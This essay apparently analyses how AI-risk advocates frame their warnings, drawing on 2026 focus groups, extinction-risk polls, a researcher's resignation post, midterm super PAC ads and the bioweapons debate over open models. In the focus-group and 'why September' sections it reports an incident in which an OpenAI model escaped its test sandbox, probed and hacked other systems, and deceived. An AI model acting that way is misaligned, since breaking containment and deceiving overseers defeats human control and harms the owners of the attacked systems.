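Focus groups that Engagious held in July and August 2026 suggest that a warning's persuasiveness depends a lot on what the speaker offers to support it. The initial plan, similar to the tech founder's on the Effective Altruism Forum, was to start with harms the audience already worried about, use the credibility gained to introduce catastrophe, and finish with regulation. In the first round, on July 28 and 29, the plan failed with conservatives at the second step because the warnings from AI executives did not convince them.

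Before the second round, held on August 13 and 20, the full extent of what people now call the Hugging Face incident became public. Hugging Face is a company whose website hosts AI models and data that developers share. In the incident, an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, or closed test environment, and hacked others. According to Engagious' summary, the model also engaged in deception. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, says two models escaped, not one, and that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in July, after the escape, asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

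Most participants in the second round had not heard of the incident before the writers put it in the script. Dangers that had seemed like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible, and people began to bring up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Because the writers acknowledged the resemblance in the script, these stories gave participants a familiar reference point rather than a reason to scoff.

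The script that worked had four parts. The first covered present problems: jobs, data centers, harm to children, dehumanization and loss of privacy. The second was the Hugging Face story, presented as an emerging problem. The third covered future problems, in which people use AI to cause a catastrophe or control others, or AI threatens humanity by itself. The fourth proposed remedies. The government would test AI systems for risks, and companies would have to report worrying incidents and keep a switch to turn a system off in a crisis. The United States would tighten export controls on AI chips, states could pass safety laws if Congress did nothing, and citizens would get more say over data centers.

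Support for these six policies did not depend on fear of catastrophe, so their advocates might not need to convince people that AI could cause extinction. But conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to the idea of "more regulation". Some conservative men worried that nothing would restrain China if America restrained itself, and most of these men favored a binding international agreement. Liberals liked the measures but doubted that anyone would enforce them, and one woman asked who was regulating the regulators.

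The Seismic survey left open why people might reject warnings of extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues suggested that reminders of death may make them defensive. If that were the main obstacle, a vivid and frightening story should have made conservatives more resistant. Instead they became more receptive, which would fit if they had previously doubted that the danger was real. This is only a clue, because the writers had made other changes too, and it gives no estimate of how conservatives nationwide would react.

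Ruth could open this speech with jobs and still tell the union branch about loss of control and why she believes it could happen. That departs from her actual reason only in the first and mildest of the five ways. In these groups, this approach did better than the version that asked people to trust executives.

### The post that everyone saw

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Axios counted 142 million views of his post. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 got 6.1 million, though Lichtenberg calls the two nearly identical. In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team with a warning that "the world is in peril", which got about 1 million views in two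 days.

X counts a view whenever a post appears on a screen, so 142 million views do not mean that 142 million people saw the post, or even that it was read that many times. But Coxon got more than twenty times as many views as Leike, and newspapers and broadcasters carried the story well beyond X. The public can no longer be said to ignore warnings just because they are about extinction, though most such warnings still get little notice, as Sharma's did seven months earlier.

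According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), the London firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico from September 13 to 15 about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Seventeen percent called it almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate. The 63% total soon circulated as a measure of fear, as in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). But someone who sees a moderate risk isn't necessarily afraid, and only 37% chose one of the two stronger answers. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that 22% thought the risk very small or nonexistent.

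This poll and older ones are worded too differently to show that belief rose. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organization, polled 2,444 American adults. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports an October 2025 Yahoo News and YouGov survey of 1,770 adults. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, polled 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) appeared on September 30, three weeks after Coxon's post.

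| Date | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Extinction caused by AI within 50 years is at least moderately likely | 22% |
| October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| September 13–15, 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
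| September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The second and third rows differ by 26 points because the questions and samples differed, not because half of those who believed in the danger changed their minds over the winter. Similar differences could explain the 10-point gap between October 2025 and the Politico poll. The wording of the question matters because a person who puts the chance of extinction at 15% might reasonably call the risk moderate and deny that extinction is likely.

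Polls that repeat a question word for word measure change better, and they show less change. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. The share more concerned was 52% in both summer 2023 and June 2026. When Quinnipiac asked in September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, the answers had hardly changed since March. Neither question is about extinction, and Pew's figures end before the Hugging Face incident became widely known.

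One repeated question did concern the end of humanity. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned that AI would cause it rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. That fits the July focus groups, where the appeal to executives' authority persuaded liberals but not conservatives. Still, 60% of Donald Trump's voters in Politico's poll saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's.

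So belief in the danger was already common before September 2026, and the figures do not show how much Coxon added to it. The number of people talking about the danger did clearly change that month.

### Belief that does not become a priority

In Jain's poll, voters who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction were hardly more likely than other voters to name AI as one of their two most important issues. Overall, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, and 6% named AI. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't name AI, which leaves about 2% who did both and about 4% who named AI without thinking extinction likely. So about 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely named AI, compared with between 5% and 6% of everyone else.

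Jain's title attributes this to not caring, but there are milder explanations. Asked to name only two top issues, a voter who is behind on the rent may pick prices and healthcare while still caring about many other things. Voters may also think politicians can do nothing about AI, or may say "likely" in a survey without meaning what a forecaster would mean by it. A reader of AI Impacts' post made a similar point, that the world would look quite different if the median person really expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction.

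Older surveys had the same pattern. Wilson quotes a 2023 finding by Rethink Priorities that 72% of adults worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects in their daily lives. When asked for the most likely cause of human extinction, 4% named AI and 42% named nuclear war. In another survey by YouGov, 41% were concerned that some technology would end the human race, but 84% were concerned about its effect on misinformation and 79% about children's development. This pattern is the strongest evidence for advocates who lead with near-term harms. They could grant that the public believes warnings of extinction and still say that the belief has no political effect.

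The gap may have narrowed by October 2026. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a national poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and about as many said so of protecting the country's workforce. Roughly half said the same about technological innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

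Ruth might reconsider her opening for the senator given that last figure, though a senator may not share the public's priorities. The result is less clear for the union branch. Respondents rated each goal separately, so they could call every goal important, and the poll doesn't measure which they would give up if they had to choose. One of those interviewed, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, put his own job first and pictured driverless trucks running on the interstate around the clock. "Human control" is also a gentler phrase than "extinction", and could mean a switch on a machine or a doctor who checks a diagnosis.

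People may also picture a different danger from Ruth's. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Still, in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 18, 2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. But an advocate who says "AI could kill us all" and hears the audience agree can't assume that they have the same danger in mind.

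There is even less evidence about whether people act on these warnings. SmarterArticles describes people reading about Coxon's warning and opening a chatbot within the hour, and treats this as a sign that their belief doesn't affect what they do. But in the October 2025 survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, and one person giving them up would not make that person any safer. Using a chatbot is therefore weak evidence about whether someone would sign a petition or vote for a candidate who promised a license.

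By contrast, local opposition to data centers blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, according to a count Lichtenberg cites. This seems to show that tangible harms move people and distant ones don't, but it may also reflect how easy it is to act. A resident who dislikes a data center can speak against its permit at a scheduled hearing, while somebody who fears extinction has no such hearing to attend. Coxon's post did prompt members of Congress to call for new rules within two days, so politicians at least reacted as though their voters cared.

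### Why September and not before

Leike, Sharma and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton had all left AI companies and warned the public before Coxon did. Lichtenberg counts Coxon's departure as at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement of this kind since 2023. Coxon's warning was nearly the same as the earlier ones, so its content cannot explain why this one spread.

Between Sharma's post and Coxon's, an AI system had broken out of a test and attacked other computers, so the warning now had an example behind it. Axios describes Washington as already "rattled" by this attack, known as the Hugging Face incident, when Coxon wrote. New details were still emerging on the day Politico released its poll, when The Express Tribune carried a report that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the main hack. But most of the people in Engagious' August groups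 had not heard of the incident. It may have mainly influenced journalists, researchers and legislators, who then gave Coxon a hearing they had not given Sharma.

Lichtenberg's own explanation gives more weight to hostility toward data centers. Hinton's warning when he left Google in 2023 came before any public backlash. Three sets of polls found that opinion turned against data centers in February and March 2026, and by September at least 71% of Americans in two national polls opposed having one nearby. An audience already angry with AI companies may be ready to believe the worst of them. If so, the founder who advised campaigners to start with data centers was partly right, because the local fights prepared people to listen to the larger warning. But people seem to have turned against data centers without becoming more worried about AI in daily life, which is a difficulty for this explanation.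 Pew's measure of concern about AI stayed flat through June 2026, well after opinion on data centers had turned.

Coxon's post may have spread through an availability cascade, which would not require any change in people's grievances. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein use this term for a process in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, then repeat it, making it seem more plausible still. A small accident at the start, such as a popular account sharing a post at the right hour, can decide which of several similar warnings spreads widely. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones. If Coxon's post did, its 142 million views are almost no evidence of how persuasive its argument was, and a campaigner who copied it word for word would probably get Sharma's result or worse.

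The last possible explanation is who gave the warning. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months in a junior position and was far less eminent than Hinton, which may have helped him. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. When executives warn about a product they are racing to build, people may suspect them of advertising it. In Politico's poll, 26% of respondents thought they were, though about half thought the warnings were sincere. A junior researcher who gives up his job is harder to suspect. Leike and Sharma had given up their jobs too, but Coxon also had support from colleagues who stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%.

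Several of these causes probably worked together. Before Politico's poll began, Amodei had also published an essay urging the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Musk and Altman had endorsed it, as Landymore reports. Respondents were reacting to all of this at once, which makes the poll harder to interpret. Wording and seniority seem to matter least, since Leike's text was close to Coxon's and Hinton was much better known. Nothing published so far separates the effect of events from that of a cascade, because both would produce a sudden burst of attention in September. If people paid attention mainly because others did, concern should fall once the subject leaves the news, but if a real incident convinced them, more of that concern should last. Quinnipiac's results came only three weeks after the post, too soon to show which happened.

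### The 2025 ranking a year later

The order that Trippenbach and colleagues found may well still hold. Protecting workers ranks level with human control in the AP-NORC poll, and more people fear misuse of AI than AI agents acting on their own. For an advocate who has one sentence and wants an American stranger to pick it out of a list, a sentence about jobs is still a reasonable choice.

Later events have undercut their broader conclusion that existential risk does not engage the public. A warning of extinction held the country's attention for weeks, and majorities now tell pollsters they take the danger seriously. The evidence for that conclusion was weak even in 2025, since 53% of Americans told YouGov in the month of the survey that AI would probably destroy humanity.

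The ranking is also out of date, and rerunning it with the same 18 messages would not fix that. None of the three messages about existential risk could mention a model escaping its sandbox and hacking other systems, because that had not happened by October 2025. In the only comparison between a warning based on authority and one based on that event, the warning based on the event did far better with the people who were hardest to reach. Advocates who still avoid the subject because of the 2025 result are relying on a test of a weaker form of the warning.

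Ruth could find out by adding a third group to her experiment on the layoffs message, one that reads about Hugging Face and loss of control. She should include the objections her opponents will raise and her answers to them, and question everyone again two months later. If the layoffs message still does better, she would know by how many points and could decide whether that difference justifies leaving her main reason out of the speech.

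## Where advocates have led with other arguments

In the 2026 midterm elections, people with much larger budgets than Ruth's faced the same choice. Two networks of super PACs, one favoring lighter AI regulation and the other stricter, bought ads in congressional races across the United States. Many of the ads didn't mention regulation, or even AI.

### Ads for and against Trump

Leading the Future, the AI industry's super PAC network, wants one national AI law that overrides state laws. According to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), it received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. It pays for ads aimed at Democrats through Think Big and at Republicans through American Mission.

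Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded the rival network, Public First. It also has a super PAC for each party, Jobs and Democracy and Defending Our Values. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic has given $40 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, on the condition that none of the money goes to elections. The nonprofit does not have to name its other donors.

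Koltai examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns and found both networks praising Trump to some voters and criticizing him to others. None of these four ads mentions AI:

| Candidate | Sponsor | Network | Attitude to Trump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Gober, Republican, Texas | American Mission | Leading the Future | For: "MAGA warrior" |
| Ben McAdams, Democrat, Utah | Think Big | Leading the Future | Against: "fought back against MAGA" |
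| Carlos De La Cruz, Republican, Texas | Defending Our Values | Public First | For |
| Colin Allred, Democrat, Texas | Jobs and Democracy | Public First | Against |

Other ads were also unrelated to AI. In *'I got crushed'*, a June Los Angeles Times article, Wieder quotes one that praised an Oregon Democrat for "standing up to big pharma" and another that told Utah Republicans that Trump said Representative Celeste Maloy would never let them down. A super PAC on Anthropic's side had spent more than $950,000 to support Maloy. When asked why, the group said she had worked on AI regulation and shown leadership on it.

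These ads are the clearest documented gap between reasons held and reasons given. Leading the Future cannot have supported both Gober for being a MAGA warrior and McAdams for fighting MAGA. Both networks state their real aims openly. The Texas Tribune (2026) lists Public First Action's priorities as keeping states free to regulate AI, protecting whistleblowers, and making companies tell the authorities in advance what advanced systems they are building. In February, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate*, the group sent candidates a questionnaire on such matters and said it wanted AI to become a standard campaign topic. Its allies' ads for De La Cruz and Allred did little to make AI a campaign topic.

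The ads show that the sponsors chose candidates for their positions on AI and recommended them to voters on other grounds, but not why the sponsors care about AI. A donor to Public First might fear extinction, fraud, or a competitor's lobbyists, and would have paid for the same ad about Trump in each case.

Campaigning on an unrelated topic also differs from choosing another argument about AI. If Ruth tells the union that her license would protect jobs, her listeners know what she is asking for, even if they don't know her main reason. Someone who votes for Gober because he is a MAGA warrior may not know that AI policy is involved. The ad doesn't persuade anyone about AI, and the winner can't claim that voters endorsed a position on AI that they never heard.

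Ads about Trump can still influence AI policy, because politicians know who paid for them. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice told The Texas Tribune that candidates typically notice who spends on their behalf, and that legislators may be afraid to anger an industry that spends heavily. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, the researcher Molly White calls these super PACs a way of sending a message to other candidates.

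### Why leave AI out?

The Texas Tribune connects the omission to polls in which most voters are skeptical of AI. That would explain Leading the Future's ads, but not Public First's, because a group that wants stricter rules ought to benefit from skepticism.

Another explanation fits both networks better. A consultant who wanted a candidate to win, for whatever reason, would probably have left AI out of the ads. Many of these ads ran in primaries, where candidates compete to seem most loyal to what their party already cares about. Axios' *Trump dominates Republican midterm ads for House, Senate* (2026) found that the vast majority of Republican ads up to mid-February were about Trump, while Democrats put much more emphasis on the economy, health care and education. The AI networks used the same themes as everyone else. Even in early June, only 6% of voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of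 their two most important issues.

The networks did argue about AI in one primary, in New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires large AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents. According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him.

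Public First's ad said that Bores, a computer engineer, had seen how dangerous unregulated AI could be, which is close to the network's stated reason for supporting him. An early ad against him was equally direct, warning that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules." But another ad from the same side focused on money that convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried's super PAC had spent supporting Bores in 2022, and asked whether he "should be shaping AI safety for our kids." A viewer would hardly guess that the sponsor objected to his safety law. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so neither network can easily treat the result as a verdict on the law.

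### The turn toward AI in the fall

By autumn AI had become a campaign theme, though candidates, parties and newer groups did most of the campaigning on it. An NPR analysis in MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* found that ads mentioning data centers rose from a handful in January to 62 in June and about 164 in August. Campaigns and outside groups spent more than $45 million on them. Five days before the election, Curi (2026) reported in *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* that Democrats were putting another $4 million into ads in four swing House districts to test the effect of voters' anxiety about AI.

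*The AI Election* (2026) counts 136 races with ads on "tech accountability," compared with only two ads that mentioned Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. It was published by the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies. The search terms included "big tech," "surveillance" and "data center," so an ad attacking a senator's donors would count even if it never mentioned AI. The most common themes were the cost of living and corruption. Some candidates warned about AI's dangers, but the group lists this among the newer approaches.

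The group argues that a message chosen by more than 130 Democratic campaigns must work, because campaigns test messages before paying to air them. Its own breakdown lists 125 Democratic campaigns, and they may not have reached their conclusions independently, since many of them probably read the same polls and hired the same consultants.

The two original networks pulled back as the subject became popular. Sledge calculated in late October that they had spent $50.7 million in primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores' race, and that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Hashim and Irwin (2026) point out in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future even spent $200,000 on Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

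### What the results can show

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) attributes three competitive general election races to Leading the Future, whose candidates, all Republicans, lost all three. Public First's Democrats won, and its Republicans mostly lost. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, so these results don't show that voters rewarded safety or punished the industry.

Florida's 25th district is a useful check on this account because the networks backed the opposite parties there from the ones it would suggest. Leading the Future backed the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, who won, and Public First backed the Republican Scott Singer. In most of these races, a candidate's party predicted the result better than the sponsor's view of AI did.

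Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans then known to have lost were AI "boosters" on its scorecard. Judging whether support for AI hurt them also requires knowing the share of boosters among Republicans who won close races. If, for example, 26 of 30 such winners were boosters, the proportion would be the same in both groups, and support for AI would have made no visible difference.

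The Democratic wave can't explain every result. Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, lost after a group opposed to AI industry money campaigned against him. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican supported by Public First, kept his seat. But *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that super PACs funded by the cryptocurrency industry also spent almost $13.5 million against Ricketts' opponent. His victory is therefore weak evidence about whether Public First's ads worked.

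None of this shows whether ads about Trump worked better than ads about AI would have. Only a randomized test could have settled that.

### Children

Public First Action's first ad ran in Tennessee in February 2026. It supported the Kids Online Safety Act and the TRUMP America AI Act, two bills by Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn. The AI bill would write into law the president's call for a national AI framework. The ad asked people to support legislation on technology, unlike the ads about Trump and MAGA.

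The ad's sponsors also worry about loss of control. In Roll Call's *Brad Carson’s latest role puts him in the fight over AI* (2026), a few weeks before the ad, Carson described his work as preventing both near-term harms, including harm to children, and the long-term danger of AI systems that people can't control. He thinks the two are connected, because if AI weakens people's judgment and damages democratic institutions, those institutions will be less able to deal with misaligned AI (systems whose goals differ from what people intended). He also expects voters' concern about jobs and children to get Congress to act.

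Carson said this under his own name to a newspaper that covers Congress, and he also counted harm to children as a problem in itself, though a critic could take his remark as an admission that children are a means to an end. His statements don't show whether he would stop campaigning if chatbots became harmless to teenagers, or if engineers solved the problem of control. The ad left out one of his stated concerns, but nobody has shown that it replaced his actual reason with another.

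Carson's statements to people who already fear AI are better evidence, because he has little to gain by hiding such a fear from them. In May 2025, FAR.AI, an AI safety research institute, published his talk *14 Ways of Looking at AI*. He raised 14 questions and chose three to discuss in more depth: the energy that data centers need, AI in warfare, and whether policymakers pay too much attention to generative AI. Loss of control was not one of the three he chose, which doesn't fit the idea that he talks about extinction in private and about children in public.

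The industry's side also appealed to child protection. Leading the Future's nonprofit arm ran ads aimed at policymakers that called for AI standards to protect children, jobs and intellectual property, as Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reports. The network's mission statement, which Michigan Public quotes, covers innovation, competition with China and the benefits of AI, but not children. The gap between its ads and its mission is at least as wide as Public First's. Its donors did not found the network to protect children, though they may care about them as well.

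### China

In Nebraska, Defending Our Values ran ads for Ricketts that praised his efforts to keep AI chips away from foreign adversaries. A campaigner who mainly feared losing control of AI might choose this argument for a Republican audience, as Ruth considered doing with the senator.

But Carson had already said in January that he and Stewart would support candidates who opposed selling America's best chips to China and who wanted reasonable guardrails on AI. Stewart repeated the point in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, where he also mentioned protecting children and workers. Chip controls were one of the network's published demands, and the ad used the usual arguments for them. Some donors may care about chips only because they expect controls to slow a dangerous race, but the ads can't show that.

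Leading the Future also cited China, but for the opposite purpose. Its ad for Gober mentioned technology only once, saying that he supported investment in Texas to "defeat China." Its spokesman Josh Vlasto asked whether people would rather have the United States or China control the technology.

The two sides' versions of the argument can be hard to tell apart. Alex Mealer, a Texas Republican whom Defending Our Values supported with about $234,000, told The Texas Tribune that American dominance over China required clear, uniform regulations nationwide. Public First Action wanted states to keep their own authority over AI. Mealer also wanted safeguards, but the other side could have used her statement in an ad.

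### Jobs

The best evidence that anyone deliberately uses the jobs argument in place of their actual reasons comes from a paper by Trippenbach and colleagues rather than from an ad. They advise opening with near-term harms, and anyone who follows that advice for the reasons they give is using a substitute argument.

Campaigns that have led with other arguments are harder to find. Public First named one of its super PACs Jobs and Democracy, but a PAC's name is not an argument. Stewart lists defending American workers among the network's causes, but the Oregon ad that promised to fight for "local jobs" made an ordinary campaign promise and did not say that AI threatened those jobs.

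The Center for Humane Technology's *AI and the 2026 U.S. Midterms* is a guide for candidates that suggests ways to talk about AI that connect with voters. It covers five challenges, from lost jobs to effects on children and teenagers, and cites a poll in which three out of four Americans worried about AI replacing jobs. The Center considered what would appeal to voters, but politicians who use the guide may care about unemployment for its own sake, as most politicians do.

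Some candidates have combined fears about job loss and existential risk. Mallory McMorrow, who ran for the Senate in Michigan, proposed measures against AI-related job loss, and Transformer's *Do voters care about existential AI risks?* presents her as thinking voters would also listen to warnings about existential risk. Ruth could give the union branch a speech covering both without hiding anything.

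### Data centers

Annie Andrews, a Democrat running for the Senate in South Carolina, called her opponent, Senator Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline." According to Newsweek, Andrews's ads presented Graham as more interested in promoting Trump's data center than in reducing the cost of living. Leading the Future's super PACs had spent $4.8 million to support Graham, who lost. In Ohio, supporters of Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted, who also lost, "the face of data centers" and blamed him for tax breaks and higher electricity bills.

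The candidates in these ads argued about bills and corruption, as candidates usually do, and nothing in the ads suggests that they secretly feared extinction. Republicans made much the same arguments. In Florida, a PAC supporting Byron Donalds for governor spent more than $2.5 million on an ad in which he promised to protect families from data centers that raise utility rates. Leading the Future had earlier put $5 million toward his campaign.

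A gap between stated and actual reasons is more plausible among the groups that paid to defeat politicians friendly to the AI industry. Two of them, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, targeted 10 candidates between them in the general election, and all 10 lost. Hashim and Irwin call both "safety" PACs, which might suggest that the groups attacked data centers and industry donations to prevent a catastrophe. Gage calls them populists, who think the problem is who controls AI rather than the technology itself. If Gage is right, the groups gave their actual reason when they attacked the industry's money, and the label "pro-safety" can wrongly suggest that a group is hiding a fear of catastrophe.

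Voters voted against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November, and most were presumably thinking about the place where they live.

### Bioweapons and open models

The dispute over bioweapons began well before the midterms and concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Developers can't recall these models after release or stop users from removing their safeguards. People who fear loss of control therefore have an obvious reason to oppose releasing the most powerful ones. The risk that a terrorist could use one to make a virus is easier to explain, so critics have wondered whether it is their actual reason for opposing release.

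In September 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI published *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, which argued that some future models might be too dangerous to release openly. Two months later the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn published *Propaganda or Science*, after checking every source the paper cited on biological risk. 1a3orn thought none of them was good evidence for the paper's conclusion. The best were statements by Anthropic based on data that outsiders could not see. Most of the rest led back to one classroom exercise at MIT, in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour about how to cause a pandemic. No comparison group had spent the hour with a search engine, so the exercise couldn't show what the chatbots added.

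1a3orn also accused Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, of paying for research that would reach the same conclusion whatever the facts were. The charge is serious, but it doesn't show that the researchers' real worry was something else, since people who sincerely fear pandemics can also cite weak studies. Open Philanthropy had also funded pandemic prevention for years before chatbots could discuss virology, which makes it less likely that bioweapons were a pretext.

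Defenders of the argument can reply that a convincing experiment might teach people how to make a weapon, and that waiting for proof is riskier when a release can't be undone. Both are reasonable arguments for caution in the absence of evidence, but neither makes the MIT exercise count as evidence.

Better studies followed. In 2024 the research organization RAND had teams plan a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model, and found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. In 2025 the *Virology Capabilities Test* tested AI models and expert virologists on difficult practical questions about laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% correctly, while the experts averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties.

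However, people who know the answers can't necessarily do the laboratory work. In a randomized trial in the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks of the kind needed to build a virus. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, and much stronger models have been released since.

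1a3orn was right about the evidence in 2023, but people who cite bioweapons today have a stronger case than the one 1a3orn examined. It is still unsettled how much current models help a novice make a bioweapon.

The counterfactual test can be applied in practice in this dispute. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology from a model's training data and found that the model then resisted considerable efforts to teach it the subject. If a developer did this successfully with a powerful open model, an opponent worried only about bioweapons should accept the release. An opponent who still objected might fear cyberattacks or loss of control, or might doubt that the filter works, and the developer could ask which.

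### What to tell newcomers

Recruiters have different aims from campaigners. Ruth needs the senator's vote only once, but a student who joins her cause may spend a career on it and will eventually learn what everyone else working on it believes.

For years, many people came to AI safety through effective altruism, whose introductions often began with a broad ethical case. The Centre for Effective Altruism's introductory course starts with how much more good some charities do than others, moves on to who deserves moral concern, and reaches the risks of AI after several weeks. Some newcomers have complained of a bait and switch. The syllabus is public, so students can see the week on AI before signing up, but if the organizers care most about that week, they are still choosing to lead with other arguments.

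In 2022, the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda wrote *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*, which argued against taking newcomers through longtermism, the view that influencing the distant future is a moral priority. He thought most of this philosophy was unnecessary. He argued that if AI has at least a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within our lifetimes, and engineered pandemics have at least a 0.1% chance, almost any ordinary moral view implies that these risks deserve a lot of work.

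The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar case in *Long-Termism vs. Existential Risk*. He thought that caring about people in the distant future rarely leads to different practical conclusions from caring about people alive today. Instead of asking strangers to care about the year 30,000, he argued, recruiters could tell them that AI might kill "you and everyone you know."

Nanda and Alexander were choosing a pitch partly for its persuasiveness, and they wanted to drop concern for future generations, a reason that some effective altruists sincerely held. Whether their shorter pitch substitutes for the speaker's actual reasons depends on how likely she thinks extinction is. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance that everyone dies amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A longtermist who believes the risk is that high would probably work on the problem even if she gave no weight to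 future generations. The danger to people alive today is then one of her actual reasons, because it would be enough by itself, so she can honestly lead with it.

Now suppose she puts the chance at one in 10 million. The expected deaths come to 800, fewer than many ordinary health programs could prevent, and she keeps working on it only because of the enormous number of people who might live in the future. If she tells a student "this could kill you," she is citing a real but tiny risk that would never have persuaded her. Nanda acknowledged that the philosophy matters again when the probabilities are very small.

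In their essays, Nanda and Alexander wanted recruiters to open with extinction because they thought newcomers would find it more compelling than moral philosophy. Trippenbach and colleagues and the tech founder later advised opening with near-term harms instead. Both could be right, since students who come to a talk on doing good are not typical voters.

Public recruitment has also become more direct. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, donors worried about existential risk spent a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take it seriously before safety groups turned to online creators. ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, got just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. It reached a larger audience on the same subject by paying creators. One collaboration got 1.6 million views, and a sponsored episode of the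 popular science show SciShow got 1.8 million.

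## Lawmakers and open talk of extinction

Some advocates who would tell a YouTube audience that AI could kill everyone still avoid the subject with politicians. If a viewer finds the warning absurd, the campaign loses one viewer, but a senator who finds it absurd may remember it the next time the advocate calls.

### The argument from acceptable opinion

The usual reasoning starts from the Overton window, the range of positions a politician can support in public without looking extreme. A senator who takes a position outside it gives opponents something to quote, so even a senator who privately shares Ruth's fear of losing control of AI might refuse to express it publicly.

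Ruth wants her license, but she would also welcome a modest bill that made AI companies report accidents. Legislators can rarely check technical claims themselves, so they rely on their impression of the person making them. If talk of extinction makes Ruth look like a crank, they may also discount what she tells them about accident reports.

Finally, Ruth could lose access to the senator. She needs many meetings, and his staff decide who gets them. After one alarming conversation, they might turn her away, and perhaps also allied groups that would never have mentioned extinction. By this reasoning, she should talk to the senator about bioweapons or chatbots, and raise loss of control only once he trusts her or the topic has become more politically acceptable.

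Whether these drawbacks justify silence depends on what she could gain by speaking. Suppose that by naming extinction Ruth raises the chance that the senator backs her license from 2% to 5%, but lowers the chance that he backs accident reports from 40% to 25%. She gains 3 points on the license and loses 15 on the reports, so speaking openly is worth it only if she values the license more than five times as much as the reports. People who agree on all these probabilities can still disagree about whether she should speak, because some think accident reports would do almost nothing to prevent extinction and others see them as the foundation for later rules.

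### Soares on courage

Nate Soares (2025) argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that advocates misjudge how lawmakers are likely to respond to talk of extinction. He argues that listeners take their cue from the speaker. They treat extinction as embarrassing if an advocate mentions it with embarrassment, but are more likely to engage if she presents it as a serious threat that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI labs also acknowledge. An advocate who once raised the subject apologetically and got a smirk has therefore learned little about how politicians would respond if she raised it confidently.

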